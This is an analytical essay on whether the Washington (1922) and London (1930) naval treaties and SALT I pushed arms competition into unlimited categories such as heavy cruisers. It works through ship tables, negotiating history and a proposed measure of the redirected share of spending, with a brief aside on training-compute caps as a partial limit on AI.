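# Arms limitation treaties that redirected competition into unregulated categories

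## What partial arms limits are and why they might move competition

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to restrain the number, qualities or use of their weapons. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* stresses reciprocity and mutual agreement, which separate arms control from disarmament imposed by a victor. States usually aim to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. Most agreements are partial limits, which restrict some categories or features of a military capability and leave others free. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy but did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships. In 1972, SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic nuclear arms, froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines)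 but did not cap the warheads each missile could carry.

Critics of the two treaties have concluded that in both cases the rivals kept competing in whatever categories remained unlimited. Redirection, in the strict sense, is growth in an unlimited category that would not have happened without the limit on another. The hardest part is showing that the limit caused the growth, because navies and missile forces change for many reasons, and growth after a treaty may have nothing to do with it.

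### Counting

A state will accept a limit only if it can check that its rival is complying, so negotiators tend to limit things that are visible from outside, such as battleships or, once satellites can photograph them, missile silos. A weapon's internal features are harder to check. Huisken's monograph on the cruise missile, a pilotless jet-powered weapon, reports that during the second round of strategic arms talks, SALT II, outside inspection, monitoring of test flights and knowledge of the carrying ship or aircraft could not reliably establish the missile's range or type of warhead. Closer inspection would help, but it would also show a rival where the weak points are.

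The simplest rule is a quantity limit, which caps the number of ships or launchers, or total tonnage. A quality limit restricts a feature of each weapon, such as its size or the calibre of its guns. The 1922 treaty used both. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and it let the signatories build any number of smaller warships as long as none displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. When nobody can see inside a weapon, negotiators can add a counting rule, such as treating every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner has ever tested on it. A treaty's counted unit is whatever it measures, such as tons, launchers or warheads.

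Limits on quantity and limits on quality are hard to separate. In *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Gessert and Cover (1976) pointed out that a ban on an improvement is a quantity limit set at zero, and that even a numerical cap depends on a judgment about which features define the category. For example, a cap on ships over 10,000 tons would cover a 10,100-ton ship but not a 9,900-ton ship that differs little from it in practice.

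The League of Nations tried to limit all weapons together, which would have left no category unregulated. Between 1925 and 1932 its Preparatory Commission looked for formulas that would convert weapons of different quality into a common measure, so that every country could cut its forces by the same percentage. According to Gessert and Cover, this produced voluminous studies but no agreement. The commission then tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, but delegates could not agree which were which, partly because the answer depends on how an army uses them. After the Second World War, negotiators revived the idea of general disarmament, gave it up again, and returned to limiting particular weapons.

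Proposals to limit artificial intelligence also have a counted unit, training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to produce an AI model by training it on large amounts of data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and takes more computing each time. A cap on training compute would also be a partial limit, since it would not restrict the efficiency of the algorithms or the computing used for inference.

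### The claim

The political scientist Hedley Bull gave the classic statement of this claim in 1971, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating SALT I. He wrote that the 1922 treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". According to the historian Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Bull warned that something similar could happen if the two governments limited only nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. May's own list of the weapons that the naval limits stimulated begins with aircraft carriers, which fit the claim badly because the 1922 treaty limited them too.

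In *The Urge to Compete*, the strategist Colin Gray (1974) quoted Bull's sentence and extended the point to SALT I, which he thought had encouraged the technological arms race. The agreement was about two years old at the time, and Gray admitted that the data were still missing. He was mostly predicting from the naval precedent.

In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, written for the treaty's centenary, Costlow (2022) stated as a general rule that agreements typically do not end competition "but merely shift that competition into other uncontrolled areas". Another of his lessons, that treaties mostly ratify what governments have already decided, is in tension with this one. Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, but its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, conceded that "There was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet", since the government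 could not pay for it. If Japan was never going to build those ships, the treaty took little away from it and left little ambition or money to redirect into other weapons. Both lessons can be partly true, but a treaty can redirect less competition when it mostly ratifies decisions already made.

### Three routes

A navy that wants more power than a treaty allows it in battleships would naturally turn to another category, such as cruisers, which can use its existing shipyards, gun foundries, trained designers and budget. Politics can add to the pressure. Herbert Scoville (1977), a former US arms control official, wrote that money saved on missile defences under the ABM Treaty of 1972 frequently went to offensive weapons, and that the politics of arms control required approval of new programmes in exchange for support for an agreement. Such a bargain has no built-in limit, so the new programmes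 may cost more than the treaty saved.

States can also compete by improving the weapons a treaty limits. If a treaty caps launchers, more accurate guidance or several separately aimed warheads on each missile (MIRVs) can make the force more powerful without changing the count. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, thought that where states can innovate, "the natural tendency is for the arms race to become qualitative". A cap on numbers would then speed up a shift already under way. An article in War on the Rocks describes this shift as an American aim in the Cold War, because with numbers capped, the Soviet Union could not answer better US weapons by building more of its own.

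The last route is to build everything up to the maximum. A navy that asks for 8,000-ton cruisers under a 10,000-ton limit has to explain to its legislature why it wants less than the treaty permits and less than its rivals will have, so the limit becomes a target. Gray found this attitude in the US Senate hearings on SALT I, where one of three "assurances" about American forces was to "Maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints" of the new agreements. Such growth is not strictly redirection when the category itself is under the limit, though it can cancel much of what the limit saved. It is also far from automatic. Costlow records that Congress was reluctant to pay for new or modernised warships through the 1920s and 1930s because it thought further agreements might limit or scrap them.

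### Programmes with causes of their own

The main objection to this idea is that weapons programmes often have little to do with a rival's moves, let alone with a treaty. Huntington noted that a country may arm to help its industry or reduce unemployment, and that the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s was apparently unrelated to anything another power did. Gessert and Cover described something like a "technological imperative" in the United States and the Soviet Union, in which weapons wear out or become outdated and a new generation appears about every ten to fifteen years. A treaty signed just before a new generation arrives will seem to have caused it.

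Competition can also move to a new category without a treaty. In Huntington's account of the Anglo-French naval race, France could not match Britain in sailing ships of the line in the 1850s, so it put its effort into steam. By 1858 each country had 29 steam ships of the line, although Britain still led by 35 to 10 in sail. France then turned to ironclads, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or building against Britain's seven, though Britain was ahead again by 1866, with nineteen to thirteen. No treaty had limited sailing ships, and France, the weaker side, moved because it was losing in that category. If the two governments had signed a treaty limiting sailing ships in 1850, later writers would surely have blamed it for the shift to steam.

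For the Cold War, the objection rests on large official studies. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites two of them. In a classified study for the RAND Corporation, finished in 1973, Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe found that the interaction between American and Soviet programmes was episodic, sluggish and too varied for any general model. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found that responses were selective and slow, and that organisational habits, budgets and technology shaped them. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) adds a 1995 study for the US Defense Department, which concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in quality, but built so many weapons mainly because its defence industry needed steady production. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) puts the objection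 most strongly, arguing that adversaries arm for their own political goals, with minimal regard for what the United States does or doesn't do.

Trachtenberg and colleagues are defending the policy view that American restraint does not bring restraint in return, and their best source supports it less than it first seems to. The passage they quote from the 1981 history rejects sweeping generalisations about action and reaction, but also those about "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of technology. It describes "complex patterns of mutual influence", which leaves room for a treaty to have an effect.

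The objection has a more basic gap, because redirection requires a state to react only to the limit on itself, not to its rival. If an arms industry that wants only to keep its production lines busy is forbidden one product, it will press for orders for another. So the 1995 finding about Soviet factories, which counts against a tight race between the two sides, is compatible with a strong redirecting effect. Evidence that the growth was already coming before the limit would defeat a claim of redirection.

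### A measure

To say how much a limit redirected, one has to compare two versions of the same years, one with the treaty and one without:

redirected share = (unlimited spending with the treaty − unlimited spending without it) ÷ (limited spending without the treaty − limited spending with it)

The top line is the extra spending that the treaty caused in the free category. The bottom line is the spending that it prevented in the limited one. An invented example, in millions a year:

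| | Battleships (limited) | Cruisers (unlimited) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 50 | 20 |
| Afterwards, with the treaty | 20 | 35 |
| The same later years, without it | 60 | 25 |

The treaty prevented 40 units of battleship spending and caused 10 units of cruiser spending, so the redirected share is 10/40, or 25%. The other 30 units were spent on other things or stayed in the treasury.

Someone who had only the first two rows would credit the treaty with the entire rise in cruisers from 20 to 35, though 5 of that 15 would have happened anyway. They would also see battleships fall by 30, when the treaty had really prevented 40. They would get 15/30, or 50%, which is twice the true figure. This mistake is easy to make with real cases. Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, used data from 1816 to 1992 and found that agreements restricting the level of arms tend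 to be made during military buildups, when spending on both limited and unlimited weapons may well be climbing.

Trusting the old building plans leads to the opposite error. Suppose a budget crisis would have cut battleship spending to 30 without any treaty, as Katō's remark suggests could happen. The treaty then prevented only 10 of battleship spending, and with the same 10 of extra cruiser spending, the redirected share is 100%. If the crisis would have cut battleship spending to 20, the treaty prevented nothing and the share is undefined. The share therefore depends on what would have been spent without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

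The share can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. Scoville's political bargains could push it above 100%, and it would fall below zero if a legislature stopped funding permitted ships because it expected the next treaty to scrap them. Spending is also a rough measure of military power and misses quality almost completely. A state that puts better missiles into a fixed number of silos may spend as much on the limited category as before. For missiles, it makes more sense to compare warhead counts with and without the treaty.

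### Evidence to look for

Since the third row of the table is always a reconstruction, the historical cases turn on four kinds of evidence.

1. Timing. Growth that starts soon after signature fits redirection, and growth that starts well before does not. Ships and missiles take years to design, however, so a weapon that enters service after a treaty may come from a decision before it. Governments can also begin to adjust while the talks are still going on.

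2. Designs that cluster at the limit. If several navies with different needs all build ships just under 10,000 tons, the rule is much the likeliest reason, because nothing in naval engineering favours that number. This is strong evidence that a treaty shaped the ships. It is weak evidence about how many of them a navy would have built otherwise.

3. The reasons decision-makers gave. Cabinet papers and private correspondence are worth more than speeches. An admiral who wants cruisers has every reason to tell his legislature that the treaty makes them necessary.

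4. Programmes that predate the treaty. The United States began to deploy missiles with MIRVs in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the agreement cannot have caused the decision to build them. It could still have changed how many the two sides built, or how fast, and an estimate of its effect has to start from the plans that already existed.

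## The Washington Treaty of 1922 and the heavy cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Japan and Britain all planned much larger battle fleets. The Auckland Star (1921) listed the capital ships in the American programme of 1916 as six battleships of 43,000 tons, four of 32,000 tons and six battlecruisers of 35,300 tons, nearly 600,000 tons in all. President Woodrow Wilson asked for more ships in 1919. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), his proposal would have added over fifty first-line ships and taken the US Navy past the British, but voters had lost interest in a bigger fleet and Congress disliked the plan. In 1920 Japan's parliament voted for the "eight-eight" fleet, which the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, later admitted the country could not afford. Britain's plans in 1921 included four battleships and four battlecruisers.

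All three governments had reasons to stop. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921 (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*), and the country's most powerful newspaper owners were denouncing warships as waste. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, looked forward to "a little surplus for the future" if the powers could agree. British and Japanese ministers also expected to lose a race against the richer United States.

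Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by arguing that the only adequate way out of the naval arms race was "to end it now". In his address, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he said that "One program inevitably leads to another" and that nobody could regulate a competition that was still going on. He proposed that navies build no new capital ships for at least ten years and that each navy's allowance of smaller warships be proportional to its capital ship tonnage, so the original American plan would have limited cruisers too.

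France and Britain would not accept the proposed limits on smaller warships. In December 1921 the French cabinet agreed to 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused any limit below 330,000 tons on smaller warships or below 90,000 tons on submarines, according to a newspaper of the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Britain's suggestion of 450,000 tons of cruisers for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan caused just as much argument. The delegates then gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and limited only the size of each one.

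So the gap in the treaty was deliberate. Negotiators tend to leave unregulated whatever some party most wants to build or keep, so that category is likely to grow somewhat after any partial treaty, whether or not the limits pushed anyone into it.

### The terms

The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), has one ceiling for each navy's capital ships and another for its aircraft carriers:

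| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty set the capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy at a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67, which the navies would reach as they replaced old ships. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships between them. Nobody could begin a new one for ten years from November 1921, except that Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. The United States could also finish two that were already under construction. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

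Two articles of the treaty covered cruisers, and neither limited their number. Article XI capped warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers at 10,000 tons, and Article XII limited cruisers' guns to 8 inches.

In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii or Singapore, so an American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight Japan would have no well-equipped base in the western Pacific for refueling and repairs.

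Two provisions let navies keep strengthening the categories that the treaty did limit. One allowed a navy to add up to 3,000 tons to an existing battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The United States also wanted to raise the elevation of some of its battleships' guns so that they could shoot farther, and quarrelled bitterly with Britain over whether this was legal. The other provision allowed each power to convert two condemned capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy made *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan made *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton think the treaty did a good deal to encourage carriers, because navies had nearly filled their battleship allowance and had hardly begun to use their carrier allowance. The negotiators had written this shift into the treaty and capped it, but they set no limit on total cruiser tonnage.

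### Why 10,000 tons and 8 inches

Most cruisers of the war years displaced 5,000 tons or less and carried guns of 4 to 6 inches. The exception was Britain's Hawkins class, which the navy ordered in 1915 to protect merchant ships on distant routes. These ships displaced about 9,800 tons and had seven 7.5-inch guns, and Britain was still finishing some of them when the conference met. The British delegates wanted a limit that would let them keep the class but stop anyone from building a larger cruiser to hunt it.

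The other navies accepted the figures with little debate because the figures suited them too. American planners had spent the two years before the conference designing cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and thought anything smaller was not worth building. Japan was planning the Furutaka class, which was smaller but would carry guns of almost 8 inches.

The maximum then became the standard, partly because of how the treaty defined a capital ship. Any new warship other than a carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches counted as a capital ship, so the ten-year pause applied to it. The most powerful surface warship a navy could order freely in the 1920s was therefore a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Navies expected a cruiser to last about twenty years, and a smaller one might meet something bigger at any time in those years. Japan's policy was to make its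 ships in every class stronger than their likely opponents. Britain would have preferred many cheap cruisers but felt it had to match Japan's.

These are the cruisers with guns of about 8 inches that the five powers laid down from 1922 to 1930:

| Power | Classes (ships, years laid down) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | Kent (7, 1924–25), London (4, 1926–27), Norfolk (2, 1927), York (2, 1927–28) | 15 |
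| Japan | Furutaka (2, 1922), Aoba (2, 1924), Myōkō (4, 1924–25), Takao (4, 1927–28) | 12 |
| United States | Pensacola (2, 1926–27), Northampton (6, 1928), Portland (2, 1930), New Orleans (first of 7, 1930) | 11 |
| France | Duquesne (2, 1924–25), Suffren (4, 1926–29) | 6 |
| Italy | Trento (2, 1925), Zara (first 3 of 4, 1929–30), Bolzano (1, 1930) | 6 |

Of these 50 ships, 44 belonged to classes designed to the 10,000-ton limit. The exceptions were Japan's first four and Britain's last two.

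### What the designers gave up

A warship's weight goes mainly into its hull, engines, guns and armour. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and every navy wanted 8-inch guns and high speed, so designers had to save weight on armour.

The two American cruisers of the Pensacola class show how far designers favoured guns and speed over armour. Each had ten 8-inch guns and engines of 107,000 horsepower, for a speed of 32.5 knots. The armour was between 2.5 and 4 inches thick on the sides and between 1 and 1.75 inches on the deck, no better than on cruisers with 6-inch guns. It could not keep 8-inch shells, like those the ships themselves fired, out of the magazines and engine rooms. The US Navy at first classed the pair as light cruisers because of their thin armour. They were also top-heavy and rolled badly until shipyards altered them in the 1930s.

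The designers had saved more weight than they needed to. *Pensacola* was completed at about 9,100 tons, some 900 tons less than the treaty allowed, and that weight could have been used for armour.

The treaty did not count fuel, because it limited ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. *Pensacola* weighed about 11,500 tons with full tanks. Adding range therefore used less of the permitted tonnage than adding armour, which suited both the Americans in the Pacific and the British on their trade routes. Britain's Kent, London and Norfolk classes could steam 8,000 nautical miles at 10 knots and had good sea-keeping but almost no protection.

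Some navies broke the limit. Japan's Myōkō class grew heavier during construction because the naval staff insisted on more weapons, and the navy later had to rebuild the ships to reduce their weight. Italy tried and failed to keep its Trento class within the limit, and had stopped trying by the time it built the better-armoured Zara class, which displaced more than 11,000 tons. The treaty made such cheating easy. The signatories had to tell one another the displacement and main dimensions of new capital ships and carriers, but not of the cruisers they built for themselves, and they had no right to inspect one another's ships.

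### Japan's missing tenth

The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of American strength, but the Washington Treaty allowed it only 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners expected to fight the American fleet in two halves, first the ships in the Pacific and later those from the Atlantic. If the whole American fleet counts as 100, a Japanese fleet of 70 would enter the first battle with an advantage of 70 to 50. A fleet of 60 would have an advantage of only 60 to 50, and the planners doubted that enough of it would survive to fight the second battle.

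Japan could recover some of the missing strength with heavy cruisers, since no ratio applied to them. Its navy meant to use them alongside the battleships in the main fleet action, and gave them heavy torpedo armament as well as 8-inch guns. They could only partly replace battleships, because an 8-inch shell would do little against a battleship's thickest armour, though torpedoes could sink one.

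Japanese politics also favored building cruisers. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, says that Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the treaty's fiercest opponent in the navy, swore that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the 60% ratio. The minister who had negotiated the treaty died in 1923, and Katō's faction then campaigned for a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one. By 1927 the naval staff held that Japan, having lost the 70% ratio in battleships, must at least keep it in cruisers. Of the reasons navies gave for building cruisers, this one comes closest to redirection in the strict sense.

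### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the Washington ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August and failed to agree, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers.

The Americans wanted a single tonnage limit for all cruisers, between 250,000 and 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and between 150,000 and 180,000 for Japan, and they wanted to use their share for large ships. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) explains the reasoning of the General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Navy on its building plans. They ranked the 10,000-ton cruiser second only to the battleship. The United States had few overseas bases, so it needed long-range ships.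 Britain had five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert to cruisers, and the Washington treaty let owners strengthen such ships in peacetime to take 6-inch guns, so American cruisers with only 6-inch guns would have had little advantage over them.

The British wanted the opposite. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, reconstructs their plan from the archives. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, proposed to divide cruisers into two kinds. The 5 : 5 : 3 ratio would apply to heavy cruisers, and new cruisers of the lighter kind would have at most 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. It then worked out how many cruisers each empire needed. For service with the battle fleet it allowed five cruisers for every three capital ships, which gave Britain and the United States 25 each and Japan 15. For guarding trade it counted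 the length of the sea routes and the traffic on them:

| | With the fleet | Guarding trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

At Geneva the British asked for 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 smaller, totaling about 600,000 tons. This was twice the ceiling the Americans proposed, and it dismayed their delegates. The British calculated that if cruisers stayed at 10,000 tons each, the American ceiling would leave the empire with about 30.

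Neither side could give way easily. Britain publicly agreed that the United States could build as many cruisers as Britain did, but ministers privately worried that if the Americans built seventy, Japan would ask for fifty, and the Admiralty would then need more than seventy. Winston Churchill, the chancellor of the exchequer, argued that equal numbers would not mean real equality, since Britain's navy was "its life" and America's was "only for prestige". Yet he doubted that Britain needed seventy, and thought a smaller claim would help avoid a race.

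The two sides moved closer on the total tonnage. According to Braisted, the Americans conceded 400,000 tons, while Time magazine reported during the conference that the sides had agreed on 450,000. They could not agree on how to divide the total between large and small ships. Admiral Hilary Jones, the chief American naval delegate, had hoped for 25 of the largest type. The dispute over gun calibre helped to wreck the conference. Two years later, when the US government asked Jones to compare the guns, he valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges.

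In February 1927, Ronald Campbell of the British Foreign Office predicted that if the powers failed to agree, the American case for building would be "unassailable". The US Congress had authorised eight heavy cruisers in 1924. By February 1929, after the Geneva talks had failed, it had authorised fifteen more. Including its older light cruisers, the US Navy then had or expected just over 300,000 tons of cruisers, roughly the limit it had offered to accept at Geneva.

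### How much of this the treaty caused

Michael Krepon makes the simplest version of the claim in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He writes that the treaty "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and that the ten-year holiday "was therefore a fiction". Hedley Bull bases a more general argument on the same events.

Several facts support the view that the treaty shifted competition into heavy cruisers. Japan began its first two in the year of the treaty, Britain and France followed in 1924, and Italy did so in 1925. Nearly all the ships were the same size and carried the same guns. Japanese officers wanted cruisers because they could not have battleships. Admiral Edward Eberle, the chief of the US Navy, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers in 1925, together with carriers, long-range submarines and improved battleships. According to Dingman, he wanted them to make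 up for the loss of forward bases, so Article XIX may have mattered more to the Americans than the limit on battleships.

The similarity of the ships is limited evidence of the treaty's influence, because American designers had settled on 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns before anyone proposed a treaty, the Hawkins class was already almost that large, and Japan's Furutaka class came from earlier plans. Italy provides better evidence, because its navy had much shorter distances to cover and no tradition of such ships, yet it built to the limit and then beyond it. The limit may also have kept cruisers smaller. Armoured cruisers had grown to around 15,000 tons before the war, and the overweight Japanese and Italian ships suggest that some navies would have gone well past 10,000 tons again without the limit. The treaty very probably explains why so many countries built this particular type of ship,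 but whether it also explains how many they built differs by country.

The argument that the treaty redirected competition into cruisers is weakest for Britain, which built the most. The Admiralty calculated that it needed 45 cruisers to protect trade, based on sea routes that the treaty had not changed. It needed another 25 for the battle fleet, based on a ratio of five cruisers to every three capital ships. That ratio gives 25 cruisers for a fleet of 15 capital ships and 40 for a fleet of 24, so a treaty that shrank the battle fleet reduced the need for cruisers.

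Navies also had to replace old ships. In February 1927 the British Empire had 48 cruisers in service, averaging just under 5,000 tons. If each lasted twenty years, maintaining that number would take 2.4 new ships a year. From 1922 to 1930 the empire laid down fifteen heavy cruisers, fewer than two a year and none in 1929 or 1930, and almost no other cruisers. Many of its existing cruisers dated from the war and were not yet due for replacement, so the navy may have built some ships earlier than it had to. But the striking change is that the cruisers doubled in size.

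In the five years after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Britain's total included the two 35,000-ton battleships that the treaty allowed.

The United States was slow to build heavy cruisers after the treaty, which weakens the claim that the treaty redirected competition into them. The US Navy laid down its first in October 1926, more than four years after the signing, and Congress at first paid for only two of the eight it had authorised. Dingman suspects that politicians were waiting for another conference to limit cruisers. The large American programme followed the failure of the Geneva conference. It is plausible that the powers quarrelled over cruisers because the treaty had left them as the main thing to compete in, but that would make the treaty a remote cause among several.

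Japan is the best example of the treaty redirecting competition into cruisers. It resented its capital ship ratio, and its battle plan allowed cruisers to do some of the work of battleships. Eight of its twelve heavy cruisers belonged to the two large classes it began building from October 1924 onwards. However, it would have built the first Furutaka-class cruisers even without the treaty.

The amount of building also counts against Krepon's word "fiction". By his own figures, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, a total of 1.78 million tons. The three navies laid down 38 heavy cruisers by the end of 1930, about 380,000 tons if each is counted as 10,000, or roughly a fifth of the tonnage given up. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, since many of the scrapped ships were old and would have been scrapped soon anyway.

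The American figures allow a fairer comparison. Of the sixteen capital ships in the 1916 programme, the United States kept three and gave up thirteen, including the two hulls that became carriers. The thirteen came to about 500,000 tons by the Auckland Star's figures. By the end of 1930 it had laid down eleven heavy cruisers, at most 110,000 tons. If the treaty caused all eleven, it redirected about 22% of the tonnage given up into heavy cruisers. If the General Board would have got half of them anyway, the share was 11%. If Congress would have cancelled half of the thirteen capital ships without a treaty, to save money, the share was between 22% and 44%, depending on whether the treaty caused half or all of the cruisers. Counting all 23 heavy cruisers that Congress had authorised by 1929 would roughly double each of these figures. The percentages are only a rough guide to spending, because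 a ton of cruiser doesn't cost the same as a ton of battleship.

Total spending supports the same conclusion. Dingman reports that finance ministers slashed naval budgets in the five years after the treaty, and that historians now generally agree that the interwar limits reduced defence spending. Hard times and war-weary voters would have lowered budgets somewhat in any case, but budgets would not have fallen as they did if the powers had moved all the money from battleships to cruisers.

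Hughes had told the conference that "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now", and when the treaty was ready he declared that it ended the naval race. None of the five powers laid down another battleship for the rest of the decade, apart from the two Britain was permitted, but they continued to compete in cruisers. Hughes had warned in his opening speech that "resolves with respect to the method of its continuance" would not cure competition. Articles XI and XII were resolves of this kind, because they limited the size of cruisers but left the navies free to compete in building them.

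## The London treaties and the ships built after cruisers were limited

The five naval powers met again in London in January 1930, and this time they limited cruisers. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives much of the credit to President Herbert Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, who had come to trust each other in 1929, when he thinks their countries were on the brink of a cruiser race.

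The powers signed the new treaty on 22 April. Its full text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The pause in battleship building would last until the end of 1936, with small exceptions for France and Italy, and the United States, Britain and Japan would take nine more capital ships out of service. Only those three accepted limits on their total tonnage of smaller warships. France would not concede equality to Italy, so both stayed out of that part of the treaty. These are the tonnages that each navy could have at the end of 1936:

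| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

A cruiser with any gun above 6.1 inches counted as heavy. Japan got the same 60% in heavy cruisers that it had resented in battleships, but over all four categories it got the 70% its navy had always wanted.

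The new treaty settled the Geneva quarrel over large and small cruisers by setting an exchange rate between them. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each, so a ton of heavy cruiser counted as about a ton and a half of light cruiser. If it gave up all three, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers, 143,500 tons of light cruisers and 45,498 tons of light cruisers built as replacements. The total of 338,998 tons was two tons less than Britain's. Britain had asked for about 600,000 tons at Geneva but accepted 339,000.

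The negotiators also closed some smaller gaps. The 1922 treaty had counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan began building a smaller one, *Ryūjō*. The 1930 treaty counted carriers of any size. The Japanese navy then doubled the number of aircraft planned for *Ryūjō*, probably because the ship would now count against its carrier allowance. According to Old Tokyo, the navy made room for them by stacking a second hangar on top of the first, which left the ship barely stable in rough seas. The 1930 treaty also required the powers to tell one another the displacement, dimensions and gun calibre of each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine, which the 1922 treaty had not.

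The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament what the three navies had given up, according to the Auckland Star's *Treaty Results* (1930). Britain dropped three planned heavy cruisers. The United States, which had come to London with a programme of 23, would stop at 15, or 18 if it used its option. Japan would stay at 12, although it had expected to build more.

### Light cruisers with fifteen guns

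The treaty capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, but each ship could still be as large as 10,000 tons and carry any number of guns. Britain hoped other navies would choose ships of 6,000 to 8,000 tons, which it could afford to build in matching numbers.

Japan could build 50,955 tons of new light cruisers before the end of 1936. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, the naval staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. For the first four, the Mogami class, the designers started from the plans of a heavy cruiser that the treaty had stopped Japan from building. The staff wanted fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots, and enough armour over the magazines to keep out 8-inch shells. It also wanted turrets that could be quickly replaced with twin 8-inch ones. These requirements could not fit into 8,500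 tons. The design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, and after repairs and strengthening the last two ships displaced 11,200.

The US Navy laid down nine Brooklyn-class ships between 1934 and 1936. They displaced about 9,700 tons and carried fifteen 6-inch guns in the same arrangement as on *Mogami*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Brooklyn III (CL-40)* describes the class as a response to the Japanese ships. The Japanese ships explain the guns better than the size, because American designers had started work in 1930 and already wanted a ship of about 10,000 tons for the distances of the Pacific. The Brooklyns had a 5-inch armour belt, thicker than that of the first American heavy cruisers. By Admiral Hilary Jones's valuation, a Brooklyn's fifteen 6-inch guns were worth more than fourteen 8-inch guns, while *Pensacola* had ten.

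Japan's admirals evidently preferred the larger gun. In 1939 and 1940, after the treaty expired, they gave each of the four Mogamis ten 8-inch guns, as the staff had planned from the start. According to NavWeaps, the navy put the old triple mountings on its new Yamato-class battleships. It also changed the other two cruisers, the Tone class, to 8-inch guns during construction. The limit had only delayed Japan's last six heavy cruisers, which raised its total from twelve in 1930 to eighteen, the number the treaty had allowed the United States.

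It is unclear how much the treaty caused the United States to build these ships. The United States gave up at least five heavy cruisers (about 50,000 tons) from its programme of 23, then laid down some 87,000 tons of Brooklyns. Taken at face value, that is a redirected share of about 175%. But the United States had put off building cruisers for years, and the treaty made special provision for it to catch up. Hall adds that President Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, was willing to pay for warships as public works. Without the treaty, he might well have ordered as many cruisers and put 8-inch guns on more of them.

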